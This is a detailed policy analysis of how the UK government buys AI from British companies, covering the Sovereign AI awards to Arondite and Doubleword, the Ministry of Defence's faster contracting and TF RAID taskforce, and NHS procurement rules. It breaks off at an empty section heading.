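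The government has two good answers. It can negotiate a lower price in return for leaving the intellectual property with the company, which would keep the contract on market terms. Or it can accept that part of the payment is a subsidy and justify it, since the Act allows proportionate subsidies that address a market failure. Investors' reluctance to fund technology that no public body has tried might well count as such a failure. Sovereign AI does not appear to have said which answer it relies on.

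### Arondite and the defence harness

Arondite, a defence technology company, won £3.1 million. It was founded by Will Blyth, a former army officer, and Rob Underhill, an engineer. Its main product is Cobalt, software that connects drones and other autonomous systems so one person can operate several of them, according to Calibre Defence's *Arondite announces plan to invest 100 million in the UK*. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Cobalt. The contract pays for two new AI capabilities on it, under the name Sovereign Harness, and is part of the work of TF RAID, the military AI taskforce.

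The harness is meant to let the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems underneath. A planning tool might send its requests directly to one company's model. If that company raised its prices, withdrew from military work or fell behind its competitors, engineers would have to rewrite the tool, test it and get it through security checks again. A harness would instead receive the tool's requests and pass them to whichever model the ministry had chosen, so engineers would mostly have to change and test one connection.

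This deals directly with the kind of dependence that the ministry has on Palantir, but it could make the ministry dependent on Arondite instead. If dozens of military systems send their questions through Arondite's software, the ministry will be able to replace any model easily but will find it hard to replace Arondite. The April terms would give the government a right to use what Arondite creates during the project, but not Cobalt, which existed before. The ministry could therefore have a right to use the harness and still need a licence for Cobalt, the platform it runs on. Sovereign AI asked for "open" and "modular" designs in this challenge. A good test of how far it got them will be whether another company could connect the harness to a different platform.

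### Doubleword and His Majesty's Token Service

Doubleword, which researchers from University College London and Oxford founded in 2021, won a contract worth £2 million over 18 months. It will give the government access, on computers in Britain, to open-weight models, which are AI models that others can download and run. The company calls the project His Majesty's Token Service, after tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. It will first test the service on the AI Research Resource, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026).

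The models need not be British for the government to keep control of them, because a foreign developer cannot switch off a copy already running in Bristol. Doubleword will also help officials to compare open models with closed ones hosted overseas on performance, cost, speed and energy use, using real government work. The results could be worth more than the service itself, because a department has a much better case for rejecting an American product on security grounds if it knows that an alternative can do the job.

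Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. It had already tripled the efficiency of this work on Isambard-AI, and its co-founder Fergus Finn said the gain "came from software alone". If a machine costs the same to run and does three times the work, the cost of each unit falls by two-thirds, which is more than the new target. The target is therefore demanding only if Doubleword measures it from the improved system, and the Cabinet Office did not give a starting point. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reported that Doubleword runs models on Isambard-AI for 90 to 95 per cent less than other leading providers. That comparison is weaker evidence if it leaves out the cost of the supercomputer, which a commercial provider would have to recover from its customers.

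The contract is also harder to classify than Arondite's. Making models cheaper to run and comparing them on real tasks is research, but giving officials access to models for 18 months could become an ordinary computer service, open to foreign bidders, if departments start to use them for daily work.

### What the first awards amount to

The two contracts total £5.1 million, slightly under 3 per cent of the £180 million. If later contracts are similar in size, the scheme will pay for about 70. Sovereign AI would have to award about £4.4 million a month to commit the rest by March 2030, the end date in the April notice, and more if the last projects are to finish by then.

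Both awards are well within the range for small AI companies. Stotles' *Project Strong* records a £226,617 contract with Defence Holdings for a prototype that combines intelligence and suggests courses of action. Adarga's agreement with the Ministry of Defence is worth up to £12 million, and ADS's *Adarga awarded expanded Defence Support AI contract* called it one of the first of its kind for an SME. The scheme looks much smaller than the contracts that large suppliers compete for. For the AI Research Resource alone, DSIT planned to spend £214 million before VAT on cloud computing, through a framework.

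| Purchase | Value |
|---|---|
| Defence Holdings, intelligence prototype | £0.2 million |
| Doubleword | £2 million |
| Arondite | £3.1 million |
| Adarga, Ministry of Defence agreement | Up to £12 million |
| The whole Sovereign AI scheme | Up to £180 million |
| Cloud computing for the AI Research Resource | £214 million before VAT |
| Palantir, Ministry of Defence agreement | £240.6 million |

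The founders welcomed the awards. Meryem Arik, Doubleword's chief executive, said the service would give government "a real choice of models". Blyth said Britain and its allies needed to adapt faster than the threats against them. Narayan presented the awards as a sign that ministers were backing their promises with money. The strongest criticism is that neither winner was an outsider. Arondite had military users, had recently won a multi-million-pound contract from the Royal Navy, and had tripled its staff to 80 during the year. Doubleword had already worked on a public supercomputer. The two companies may well have been the best applicants, and a scheme for prototypes ought to choose companies that can build them. But ministers promised to help companies that lose public contracts because they have no track record, and these awards do not show that the scheme has done so.

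Ministers also hope to stop start-ups leaving the country. At the launch, ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* cited a 2025 Founders Forum Group survey in which one in three AI start-ups said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Many were struggling to find capital and staff. A contract brings in money and can attract more. Both winners will do all their development in Britain, but that condition covers only the project. A company that owns its results can later sell them, or itself, to a foreign buyer.

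### When the prototype works

HM Treasury said at the launch that the scheme would give companies "a credible route to wider adoption". It did not promise that any department would buy a successful prototype, and the research exemption does not allow a department to extend the contract to cover full use.

A start-up might win £2 million over 18 months for software that monitors AI agents. If the tests went well, the department might want to use the software everywhere, at a cost of £6 million over four years. That would be an ordinary purchase far above the threshold, so the department would normally have to hold a competition. If it required bidders to have turnover of twice the yearly contract value, they would need £3 million a year. The start-up would have earned about £1.3 million a year from the scheme, so without other customers it would not meet this requirement, from which it was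 exempt the first time. The department could set a lower requirement, or none, but the scheme does not oblige it to.

The start-up would have one advantage, since it has spent 18 months learning at public expense how the department works. Palantir had a similar advantage after its early work for the NHS. But the department has to treat bidders alike, so it may need to tell the start-up's competitors what it learned from the tests. The research money has also stopped. The department may keep using the prototype under its usage rights, but somebody has to maintain it, and a company with eight staff cannot do that unpaid for a year while officials compare bids.

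The department might be able to justify a direct award because the start-up owns the rights to its software. That justification is weaker if a large company sells software that does roughly the same job, because the department then has an alternative. The department's own right to use the results also weakens the argument that it depends on the start-up. The start-up is in the strongest position if its prototype works and is unlike anything else on the market, but most prototypes will not meet both conditions.

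A department could avoid the gap by running a competition with several stages, which the Act allows. It could pay three companies to build prototypes and then buy the best one for wider use under the same procedure, so the start-up would not have to start a new bid. But the whole purchase would then count as covered procurement from the first day, open to foreign companies with treaty rights and subject to the full rules on notices and challenges. The scheme can move quickly and admit only UK-registered companies because it leaves out the later purchase.

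Arondite is better able than most future winners to survive the wait, because it has a navy contract to pay its staff and several units already use its software. The Ministry of Defence also has more legal freedom than other departments to buy from a British company afterwards, because the trade agreements cover little of its military spending.

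## Faster buying at the Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence's legal freedom helps a start-up only if the start-up gets a contract before it runs out of money. Employing eight engineers at £100,000 a year each costs £200,000 over three months and £2.4 million over three years. In March 2025 the Treasury announced targets for signing defence contracts sooner, including a three-month target for software and drones. The ministry adopted the new system on 1 April 2026, and in June it set up TF RAID, the military AI taskforce. By early December the ministry did not appear to have published any figures on whether it was signing contracts sooner.

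### Three tracks for three kinds of purchase

The ministry now sorts its purchases into three segments and sets a target for each. Pinsent Masons' *UK defence sector opportunities arise from spring statement* (2025) quotes the Treasury's original wording. Luke Pollard, the defence minister, confirmed the earlier averages in a written answer that October (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)).

| What the ministry is buying | Earlier average time to contract | Target |
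|---|---|---|
| Major platforms, such as tanks, frigates and aircraft | Six years | Two years |
| Modular upgrades, such as communications, sensors and weapons | Three years | One year |
| "Rapid commercial exploitation", such as drones and software | None given | Three-month cycles |

*Segmentation shake up*, a briefing by the law firm Burges Salmon, puts AI in the fastest group, which is right for software the ministry can buy more or less ready-made. But a lot of military AI will be bought as part of something else, such as a sonar upgrade or an uncrewed ship, and is likely to move at the pace of that purchase. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), its spending plan to 2030, the Ministry of Defence expects spending on AI and autonomy to rise from £380 million in 2026–27 to £1.3 billion in 2029–30, and says AI will also feature in many of its larger programmes.

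UK Defence Journal explains that "time to first contract" runs from when the ministry identifies a requirement until it has a supplier under contract. Pinsent Masons, however, described the three-month target as running from the tender, which would leave out the time officials had spent deciding what they wanted.

Even the wider definition may leave out part of the wait. Under the investment plan, the ministry will start work on a new capability only once its accounting officer judges it affordable. This is a sensible rule for a department that has often started projects it could not pay for. But if officials wait until the money is available before formally identifying a requirement, the measured time will fall even when soldiers wait just as long.

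### The 6.5-year comparison

Some accounts exaggerate the speed-up that the three-month target represents. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it with "a previous average of 6.5 years". That average covers only contracts worth more than £20 million, while TF RAID has about £25 million to spend in a whole year. The average is not limited to major platforms, but it leaves out the small software contracts that the fast track is meant for.

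The 6.5-year figure is also higher than both of the ministry's averages, six years for platforms and three for upgrades, so it probably rests on a different set of contracts or a different way of counting. A fair comparison would use the ministry's previous average time for software contracts of a similar size. Pollard gave no such figure in his October answer. The ministry may well buy software faster than before, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without that figure.

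### What the Procurement Act allows in defence

The ministry did not need a new law for any of this. Totis Kotsonis, a procurement lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said in 2025 that the Procurement Act was already flexible enough. But the Act's minimum periods take up about two months out of three in a two-stage competition. Companies normally get at least 25 days to ask to take part and, if the documents are online, another 25 to prepare a tender. A standstill of eight working days follows. That leaves officials one month to write the requirement, read the bids and get approval to spend. A single round of bidding would save 25 days, and a direct award would save more.

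The Act also has special rules for defence and security contracts. The category covers military equipment and the goods and services that go with it, including software for military purposes. Besides letting the ministry exclude most foreign bidders, the rules differ from the ordinary ones in three ways that matter for AI:

- **A higher threshold.** The full rules apply to most defence goods and services only above roughly £400,000, about three times the usual limit for central government. A £300,000 trial of a military planning tool falls below it, while a £300,000 trial of software for the ministry's pensions office does not.
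- **Longer frameworks.** A defence framework can run for eight years instead of four. This saves the ministry from repeating competitions, but an ordinary framework can then keep new companies out for twice as long.
- **More freedom to change a contract.** The ministry may modify some contracts to take advantage of new technology, or to limit the harm that new technology could do, without holding another competition.

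The freedom to change contracts suits AI because a model that was good when the ministry signed the contract may be outdated a year later. But this freedom helps only companies that already have a contract.

The ministry has at least one large open framework for AI. According to CSIS, 26 suppliers, half of them British SMEs, can provide decision-making software to the army's ASGARD targeting programme through the £900 million Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence framework.

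### The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched TF RAID during London Tech Week in June 2026. It reports directly to the chief of the defence staff, the head of the armed forces. In January 2025, the Commons defence committee had recommended that the chief of the defence staff lead on bringing AI into the forces, because it found that responsibility was scattered and that the head of the ministry's AI centre was too junior to change much. Sir Richard Knighton, the current chief of the defence staff, promised that the taskforce would not be "just another piece of window dressing".

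It has four areas of work, which the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) sets out:

- Combining intelligence from different sources quickly and reliably enough for commanders to act on it.
- Understanding the electromagnetic environment, meaning who is transmitting, jamming or listening, in places where an enemy is disrupting signals.
- Automating parts of military planning.
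- Operating swarms of uncrewed systems.

The taskforce's £100 million is ringfenced and has to last four years. The ministry pays Palantir an average of about £80 million a year under the contract it awarded in December 2025, more than three times the taskforce's yearly budget. TF RAID can fund experiments and bring a few tools into use, but the money to supply any of them to the whole army will have to come from other budgets.

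It works in "sprints" of six to nine months, each meant to produce something the forces can use. A sprint that began in July would finish between January and April 2027, so the lack of published results does not yet count against it.

### What TF RAID is exempt from

When the ministry announced TF RAID in *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, it said the taskforce had "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" but did not list them. It does not appear to have listed them since. The investment plan refers only to "permissions and operating freedoms".

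The exemptions might cover some of the ministry's ordinary controls. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026), an Investment Approvals Committee decides on major proposals and sets the rules for the smaller ones it delegates. It does most of its work in writing but meets once a month to consider the hardest cases. A hard case that just misses a meeting could wait a month for the next one, which is a third of a three-month target. Letting TF RAID approve its own small projects, or use a shorter business case, would save a lot of time. The permanent secretary, as accounting officer, would still have to answer to Parliament for the money.

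None of this changes procurement law. The ministry can relax its own rules, and the Treasury can relax some of its own, but neither can exempt part of a department from an Act of Parliament. TF RAID belongs to the ministry, so the Procurement Act, including the section 90 duty not to discriminate, applies to what it buys. It can use only the exemptions and grounds for direct award that are available to the rest of the ministry.

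The taskforce also invites companies to submit ideas through an "Industry Front Door", but the ministry states in *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* that this "does not constitute a procurement process". Submissions may influence future experiments and competitions, which the ministry will run through "the appropriate commercial channels". The ministry expects so many submissions that it may not reply to all of them. A small company could use the form as an easy way to get noticed, but it would still need to look for contracts elsewhere.

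The ministry named Rowden, a British engineering company, as one of the taskforce's first partners but did not mention a contract. The Sovereign AI scheme is paying for Arondite's work with TF RAID.

### UK Defence Innovation and the thirteen small contracts

UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), which the ministry launched in July 2025, has a much larger budget of £400 million a year. It looks for useful commercial technology of all kinds, pays companies to develop it for military use, and has regional teams to find small firms and university spin-outs. Reeves promised in March 2025 that the budget would rise over time, but the investment plan gives UKDI £1.6 billion over the four years to 2030, which is still £400 million a year and therefore a cut after inflation.

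The best evidence that the ministry can buy quickly comes from a smaller scheme. In early 2026 it opened a £20 million fund to find the next "defence unicorn" (a unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion). The fund was for British technology companies that had done little or no business with the ministry. On 19 May the ministry announced contracts with thirteen of them, the largest worth £4 million (Ministry of Defence, *Government backing future British 'defence unicorns' as new contracts awarded*). More than half of the companies were new to defence.

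Pollard (2026), in *Keynote Speech at DPRTE 2026*, said in March that the ministry had signed the first contracts just over two months after launching the fund. The full list followed less than four months after the launch. For a small company, that is much better than waiting for years. The chief executive of SpaceAM, one of the winners, said the company had hired six staff within five weeks.

The conditions were unusually favourable, however. The ministry had already set the money aside, and it was looking for promising companies across several fields, so it did not have to agree a detailed requirement for one product. It gave the work to Commercial X, a team that specialises in buying digital technology quickly. Only some of the contracts involve AI. The ministry did not explain its legal basis for reserving the contracts for British companies, though the research exemption and the rules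 on defence contracts could both allow it.

Kraken, one of the thirteen, makes uncrewed boats. By the time of Pollard's speech in March, it already had an order for 20 vessels for the Royal Navy.

The ministry plans to expand the scheme to as much as £100 million over four years. A start-up has at least five places to try: this scheme, the new Defence Office for Small Business Growth, which Pollard called "a one-stop shop", UKDI, TF RAID and the Sovereign AI competition.

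### The target for small companies

The ministry has also promised to increase its spending with SMEs by £2.5 billion, or 50 per cent, to £7.5 billion by May 2028. It has not made clear whether the £7.5 billion is a yearly figure or a total for several years.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Tussell's *Defence procurement tracker* puts the SME share of the ministry's direct procurement spending at 5 per cent in 2024, compared with 11 per cent across central government. If the ministry spends about £31 billion a year on procurement, 5 per cent is roughly £1.6 billion, or nearly £5 billion over three years. Under the second reading, the ministry would be aiming for about £2.5 billion a year, or 8 per cent of today's spending. Small companies would still get a smaller share than they do from other departments, and their eventual share would be below 8 per cent because the defence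 budget is growing.

The target does little to help AI companies in particular, because a boatyard counts towards it as much as a software company does. In the same March speech, Pollard announced contracts to maintain the forces' small boats. He said smaller firms would get almost £200 million of the work, which is ten times the original unicorn fund.

### Doubts from founders, investors and MPs

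A week after TF RAID's launch, *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* (Coulter, 2026) reported that founders and investors liked the idea but doubted the ministry could buy fast enough. Craig Beddis runs Hadean, which makes military simulation software, and sits on a council that brings ministers and the defence industry together. He said start-ups could not survive on free trials, which he called "SME philanthropy". He also said Hadean had found it easier to grow by selling to the American military. Andy Bloxham of the investment firm Foresight Group called TF RAID "a credible attempt to move at the speed of software" but worried that it sat on top of a system built for something slower.

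These people have an interest in quicker contracts, and in June they were mostly describing the old system, since the new one was ten weeks old. But their complaints match what MPs had already heard. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) relied largely on evidence from early 2024. Witnesses described the ministry as slow and "very difficult" to work with. They said it specified products in such detail that companies had no room to suggest something better, and that small firms struggled to get security clearance for their staff. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, said that fewer than one in five of the sector's start-ups lasted four years. Such a company could easily close before a three-year purchase reached the contract stage.

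The committee's most important finding was that the ministry was good at paying for prototypes but struggled to turn them into equipment the forces use in large numbers. Few small companies that had won grants from the ministry's earlier innovation body had gone on to sell at scale. The three-month target does not directly address this problem, because it measures only the time to the first contract.

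Soare also thought that officials were too anxious to avoid purchases they might regret, and that they did not account for the military capability they lost by waiting. The previous government had promised faster buying in February 2024 with a new procurement model, under which the ministry would buy a basic version of a product and improve it while it was in use. The ministry acknowledged then that changing its culture would take longer than changing its process.

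Ministers now accept much of the criticism. Pollard told suppliers in March that it had "not always been easy for SMEs to access defence", and said the ministry was removing "stupid rules" that held up deliveries. In June the ministry's leaders promised to look for a way of buying AI that avoids dependence on one supplier and causes small British companies as little trouble as possible. The investment plan was meant to show companies more clearly what the ministry wants to buy. The trade body techUK welcomed the plan's emphasis on AI but said members still needed "programmes of record with clear routes to market", meaning established, funded programmes they could sell to. The committee had asked for much the same thing seventeen months earlier.

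Even with a faster buying process, companies may still wait for contracts if the Treasury has not decided the budget for their products. In October Healey said that other departments' budgets would have to fill a £4.7 billion gap in the plan, according to Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026). In December The Straits Times reported that funding gaps were still unresolved.

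### Buying AI quickly and keeping it working

CSIS raises a different objection, that the ministry has made buying faster but still buys software and AI through a framework designed for physical equipment. A tank changes little in the six months after it passes its tests, but a system that recognises vehicles in drone footage can get worse when the enemy changes its camouflage or the season changes. The supplier then has to retrain the system, and the ministry has to check that the new version is safe.

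If each update needs the full set of checks, the forces will use an old version while they wait, and the ministry will lose the time it saved on the contract. CSIS recommends a quicker route for routine retraining, with full checks only when the system's design, purpose or level of risk changes. It also wants contracts to pay for monitoring and updates from the start. It further recommends leaving a copy of the model and its training data with a neutral third party, so that the ministry can keep the system running if a small supplier fails. That would reduce the risk of buying from start-ups, as ministers want to do, though founders may be nervous about handing over their most valuable property.

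These terms take time to negotiate, and an official with a three-month target has a reason to leave them out. Standard clauses would solve most of the problem, because officials would not have to redraft the terms for each purchase. The ministry already tells buyers in its AI rules to consider access to data and models, but CSIS found that the ministry's standard contract conditions do not yet cover items such as training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

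### No published contract times

The ministry does not appear to have published average contract times since April 2026. When an MP asked about the reforms in the summer, Pollard repeated the targets and said that more than 300 purchases had used at least one of six new "commercial pathways" since March 2025, UK Defence Journal reported. The pathways are ready-made approaches that buyers can choose for themselves. The figure shows that officials are using them, but not how long the purchases took, and the count began a year before the three-track system. In October Streeting restated the targets, according to EconoTimes' *Streeting Sets Faster UK Procurement Targets, Reaffirms 3.5% Defense Goal* (2026).

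It is too early to expect results for frigates, because the ministry has until April 2028 to meet the two-year target for a requirement it identified in April 2026. The software fast track, however, had been open long enough by December to complete two cycles and start a third, so results could reasonably be expected.

If the ministry counts only contracts it has already signed, the first average contract times will look good whatever happens, because the slow purchases will still be unfinished. A better measure would be how many of the software requirements that officials identified in, say, summer 2026 had a contract three months later. The ministry must publish its first yearly update on the investment plan by July 2027. It has promised to report on progress and spending, but has not committed to including contract times.

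## How the NHS buys AI, and which of the new rules reach it

Unlike the Ministry of Defence, which is a single buyer, the NHS is made up of hundreds of separate buyers. In England alone, 215 NHS trusts each assess and approve new technology for themselves, according to *NHS Launches 'Innovator Passport' to Accelerate MedTech Adoption* (2025). PPN 025, the June guidance on the national security exemption, is binding on the few national bodies that place the largest orders, but not on the hospitals that a start-up would normally approach first.

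### Who buys what

The Department of Health and Social Care mostly sets policy, but it occasionally buys technology itself. In April 2024 it published an award notice, *NHS AI Deployment Platform* (2024), for a national system for running AI tools. A day later it published a second notice, for prostate imaging software to go with that system. NHS England, which oversees the health service's data and IT, buys national systems such as the Federated Data Platform. Integrated care boards buy for their areas, and trusts buy for their hospitals. Shared purchasing bodies such as NHS Supply Chain set up frameworks that the others can order from.

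Local NHS organisations buy most AI tools. HSJ's *Shortlist 2027*, a list of finalists for the health trade magazine's awards, gives an idea of who the customers are, though it is poor evidence that the products work. Hospital groups in Leicester and Northamptonshire use a note-taking assistant from Accurx and Tandem Health. The critical care department at Guy's and St Thomas' in London uses AI to draw up staff rotas. The care board for Hampshire and the Isle of Wight worked with the company Beam Up on a tool for its continuing care team.

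| Purchase | Usual buyer | Does PPN 025 bind the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging tool for local hospitals | A trust or group of trusts, often with national funding | No |
| Note-taking assistant | A trust, care board or GP practice, often through a framework | No |
| Imaging tool for a national platform | The health department | Yes, from £5 million |
| National data platform | NHS England | Yes, from £5 million |

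Shared purchasing bodies are harder to classify. PPN 025 applies to central departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies, and a publicly owned company like the one that runs NHS Supply Chain does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

### The planned abolition of NHS England

NHS England is a non-departmental public body, so PPN 025 applies to it for as long as it exists. According to the government's summary of impact assessments for the *Health Bill* (2026), Starmer's government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England and merge it into the health department by March 2027, if Parliament agreed. The bill reached the Commons in May 2026.

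After the change of prime minister, the Institute for Government's *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* suggested that the new team might drop the plan to abolish NHS England. So far they have kept the bill going. It was at committee stage in the House of Lords in late October, when The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) called for further amendments. In mid-November, a government fact sheet on patient voice still described the bill's changes as proposals (Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026)).

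Abolishing NHS England would make little difference to national purchases, because PPN 025 also binds the health department. But the bill would give some of NHS England's functions to integrated care boards, as Parkin explains in *Health Bill*. The guidance would no longer cover any buying that goes with those functions.

The bill would also strengthen ministers' control over care boards and trusts, according to Hainswortjh (2026), in *Briefing note*. A future health secretary might use that control to make hospitals follow PPN 025, although ministers have not presented the bill as a way to do this. That control may not be needed, because the health service already applies another Cabinet Office note, on social value, to all purchases for NHS bodies as its own policy. It could adopt PPN 025 the same way, but does not appear to have done so.

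### When a health contract falls outside the Procurement Act

Since January 2024, England has had separate rules for buying healthcare services, called the Provider Selection Regime. They apply when NHS England, a care board, a trust or a council pays an organisation to treat or diagnose patients, whatever the contract is worth. They do not cover the health department. The Procurement Act still covers purchases of equipment, medicines and software.

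The regime gives buyers more freedom than the Act does. A buyer can keep an existing provider without a competition if the provider is doing a good job and the new contract is not considerably different. It can also choose the provider it judges most suitable without a competition, or invite bids in the usual way. In every case it must consider quality and innovation, value, how well services fit together, access for patients, and social value.

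Most AI tools fall under the Procurement Act because they are software rather than healthcare. An example is a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray for the hospital's own radiologists to diagnose. If the hospital instead pays a company to make the diagnosis, using the company's own clinicians and AI, it has probably bought healthcare. HSJ's finalists include a harder case, an "AI MSK service" for musculoskeletal problems such as back and joint pain, which Flok Health provides with a community trust in the East of England. A service that assesses and treats those patients itself looks much more like physiotherapy than software.

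When a contract mixes the two, the regime applies only if healthcare makes up most of the value and the buyer could not reasonably have bought the parts separately. A trust therefore can't avoid the Act by adding a few clinic appointments to a large software order.

A policy of buying British cannot rely on the national security exemption in contracts that the Procurement Act does not govern, because the exemption is only from that Act. Britain's treaty with the EU also leaves out human health services, so a trust takes less legal risk in preferring a local clinic to a German one than in preferring British software. But the regime contains no preference for British providers, and its easiest route favours the existing provider.

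### A £6 million tool, bought nationally and then by one trust

Suppose NHS England wants to spend £6 million over three years on an AI tool that reads patients' records and drafts letters to their GPs. PPN 025 applies because the purchase is above the £5 million threshold and involves health data. NHS England should go through the same steps as the Home Office with its passport software, and will probably need the Treasury's consent to reject the Sector Lead's advice.

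If one large hospital trust buys the same tool for the same £6 million, the Procurement Act still applies, American and German companies have the same treaty rights, and the patients' records are just as sensitive. But the trust does not have to contact anyone. Under the Cabinet Office's note, bodies outside central government "can consider their own pipelines in the context of the guidance" (a pipeline is a list of planned purchases).

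The trust could still use the exemption, which the Cabinet Office confirms "is available to all contracting authorities", but it would be taking a considerable legal risk. A national buyer can argue that losing the tool would disrupt hospitals across the country. A single trust would have to show that national security depended on its own letters, probably without specialist security staff. The treaty argument is likely to fail for ordinary healthcare software even when the health department makes that argument, and a trust would have a weaker case.

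A single trust would rarely spend £6 million on one AI tool. Twelve trusts would more probably spend £500,000 each with the same supplier. The Cabinet Office tells buyers to add up fragmented spending over the life of a contract, but these would be twelve contracts with separate buyers, each far below the threshold. The health service would depend on the supplier as much as if NHS England had signed one contract, but no official would have had to consider whether that dependence was wise.

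A national framework could close part of this gap. If NHS England set one up, it would choose which companies could join, and it could take the Sector Lead's advice when choosing. Trusts would then order from a list that already reflected that advice.

### The NHS's own plans for faster buying

Most of the effort to speed up NHS buying comes from the 10 Year Health Plan, which the Starmer government published in July 2025, well before Livermore's interview. Hill Dickinson's *The 10 Year Plan*, a law firm's summary, lists five measures that concern technology:

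- An "innovator passport", to be introduced over two years, so that other NHS organisations can take up a product that one of them has thoroughly assessed.
- Value-based procurement, a standard method for judging medical technology on its results as well as its price.
- An NHS HealthStore of apps. NICE, the body that advises on which treatments are worth their cost, would evaluate them, and the NHS would buy them once from a central budget.
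- A framework for ambient AI, the note-taking assistants that listen to a consultation and write it up. Trusts and GPs could order from it.
- A national purchase of a digital platform for neighbourhood health services.

The passport is meant to reduce the effort companies waste on filling in separate forms for each trust. At two weeks per trust, one employee would need more than eight years to complete the forms for all 215. According to Healthcare Management's *Innovator passports to fast-track technology in 10-Year Health Plan*, the health department planned to run the passport through MedTech Compass, a website that shows NHS buyers which products are available.

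A passport should spare a company from repeatedly answering the same questions about safety and data protection, but each trust still has to want the product, find the money and buy it lawfully. Some checks also have to stay local, because a tool that is safe in one hospital may cause trouble in another that stores its test results differently.

Central purchasing would help successful companies more, because a start-up whose app was bought for the HealthStore could reach the whole country with one sale. It would also make companies more dependent on a single decision, since one that NICE turns down may have nobody else to sell to, whereas one turned down by a trust can try another.

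The plan's timetable has slipped a little. Healthcare Digital's *NHS & UK Government Set Radical Course with 10-Year Plan* reported that the standard method for value-based buying was expected early in 2026, but the health department published it in June.

### Money for cancer diagnosis and the July rollout

Also in June, the government announced £20 million to put AI tools for reading chest X-rays into every trust in England by 2029. Half of trusts already had them. In the same announcement, the government promised £8.1 million to develop and test six newer technologies at 12 trusts and one GP partnership in England and Scotland (Department of Health and Social Care, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, 2026).

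Whether the X-ray money meets the PPN 025 threshold of £5 million depends on who signs the contract. A single national purchase of £20 million would be four times the threshold. If the government instead divided the money equally among the half of the 215 trusts without the tools, each would get a little under £190,000. The real shares would be larger, because some trusts, such as ambulance services, do not X-ray anyone, but they would still be far below £5 million.

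In July the NHS announced "a major rollout of new artificial intelligence tools" to cut waiting times, Aldane reported in *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*. The rollout is part of a £10 billion programme, and only some of that money will pay for AI.

### Whether any of this favours British companies

None of these measures appears to give British companies a preference. An American company with a product that one trust has approved should be able to benefit from the passport as much as a British one, although Wes Streeting, who was health secretary when it was announced, presented it as relief for "Britain's leading scientific minds". The American company may benefit more, because it is likely to have the sales staff to approach the other 214 trusts. The X-ray announcement did not mention where the suppliers came from.

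The Department of Health and Social Care's *Value based procurement national standard guidance for medical technology* (2026) sets out how NHS buyers should award marks when buying medical devices, including AI products. At least 60 per cent of the marks must go to value, which includes at least 10 per cent for social value. The product's cost over its whole life can count for at most 40 per cent.

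A bidder's cost score is the lowest bid divided by its own bid, multiplied by the weighting for cost. If an American tool costs £5 million and a British one £6 million, and cost counts for 40 per cent, the American company gets the full 40 marks and the British company gets 33.3, so the British company has to make up 6.7 marks on quality. The gap would be much larger in a competition decided mainly on price. The lower weighting helps any company with a better but more expensive product.

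A company gains very little simply by being British. Under supply risk, it can offer "UK-based or alternative manufacturing" as evidence that it could keep supplying the NHS in a crisis, so a factory in Ireland could also count. The supply chain questions are optional, and manufacturing sites matter much less for software than for physical products such as syringes.

The Cabinet Office encourages departments to use social value to support jobs, but buyers who follow the health department's guidance cannot use the social value marks to reward British jobs. The guidance gives them four outcomes to choose from, even when they are buying AI: lower carbon emissions, less packaging, better instructions for use and disposal, and action against modern slavery.

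The only concession to small companies is that buyers can ask them fewer questions, which helps because each answer is meant to be 750 to 1,250 words long.

### The March answer to Parliament

The government began its campaign without formally assessing how far the existing procurement rules were a problem. On 17 March, the day of the Mais lecture, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers had assessed how far public procurement frameworks allowed the NHS and the Ministry of Defence to support AI made by UK companies. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on 31 March that the science department had "not made a formal assessment to date", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

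By then Livermore and Ward had both announced their plans. The government may have had good informal reasons to think the rules held companies back, since founders had complained about them for years. But without an assessment, ministers could not say whether hospitals were not buying British AI because of the law, caution, or a preference for other products. Each would need a different remedy, and PPN 025 mainly deals with caution in central government.

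Lloyd added that ministers from the science department, the health department and the Ministry of Defence had formed a working group to explore how government works with innovative UK companies. This is the closest match so far to Livermore's missing taskforce, since it covers the same two sectors and was active within weeks of his interview. However, Livermore had described a body that would pilot faster purchases, while this was a group of ministers discussing the problem. The government does not appear to have published anything the group decided, and one of the three departments no longer exists.

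### The NHS productivity challenge

The Sovereign AI scheme is the only new measure that both covers the NHS and restricts its contracts to UK-registered companies. Its NHS challenge opened at the end of August, but no award had been announced by early December. The scheme's first two winners came from other challenges.

Three months is a short time to choose a research supplier, and an NHS award could easily follow. The organisers also treated the first competitions as a trial of the scheme, according to HTN's *First procurement competitions launch for £100m sovereign AI scheme*. But the health challenge is probably the hardest of the four to turn into sales.

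Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page asks companies for "measurable system-wide efficiency gains". A company can test a prototype in a few hospitals, but the results will not prove much about the whole system. The company also has to find the hospitals. Its contract is with central government, while the doctors and nurses who would use the product work for trusts with their own managers and priorities.

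The structure of the NHS causes more difficulty after the research ends. If Arondite's software works, the Ministry of Defence can buy it for all the armed forces, but a health company with an equally good result has to persuade trusts one at a time, unless NHS England or the health department decides to buy for everyone. The innovator passport would help, and a company that had completed a Sovereign AI project would be a good candidate for one, but ministers do not appear to have connected the two schemes.

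### Obstacles that buying rules do not touch

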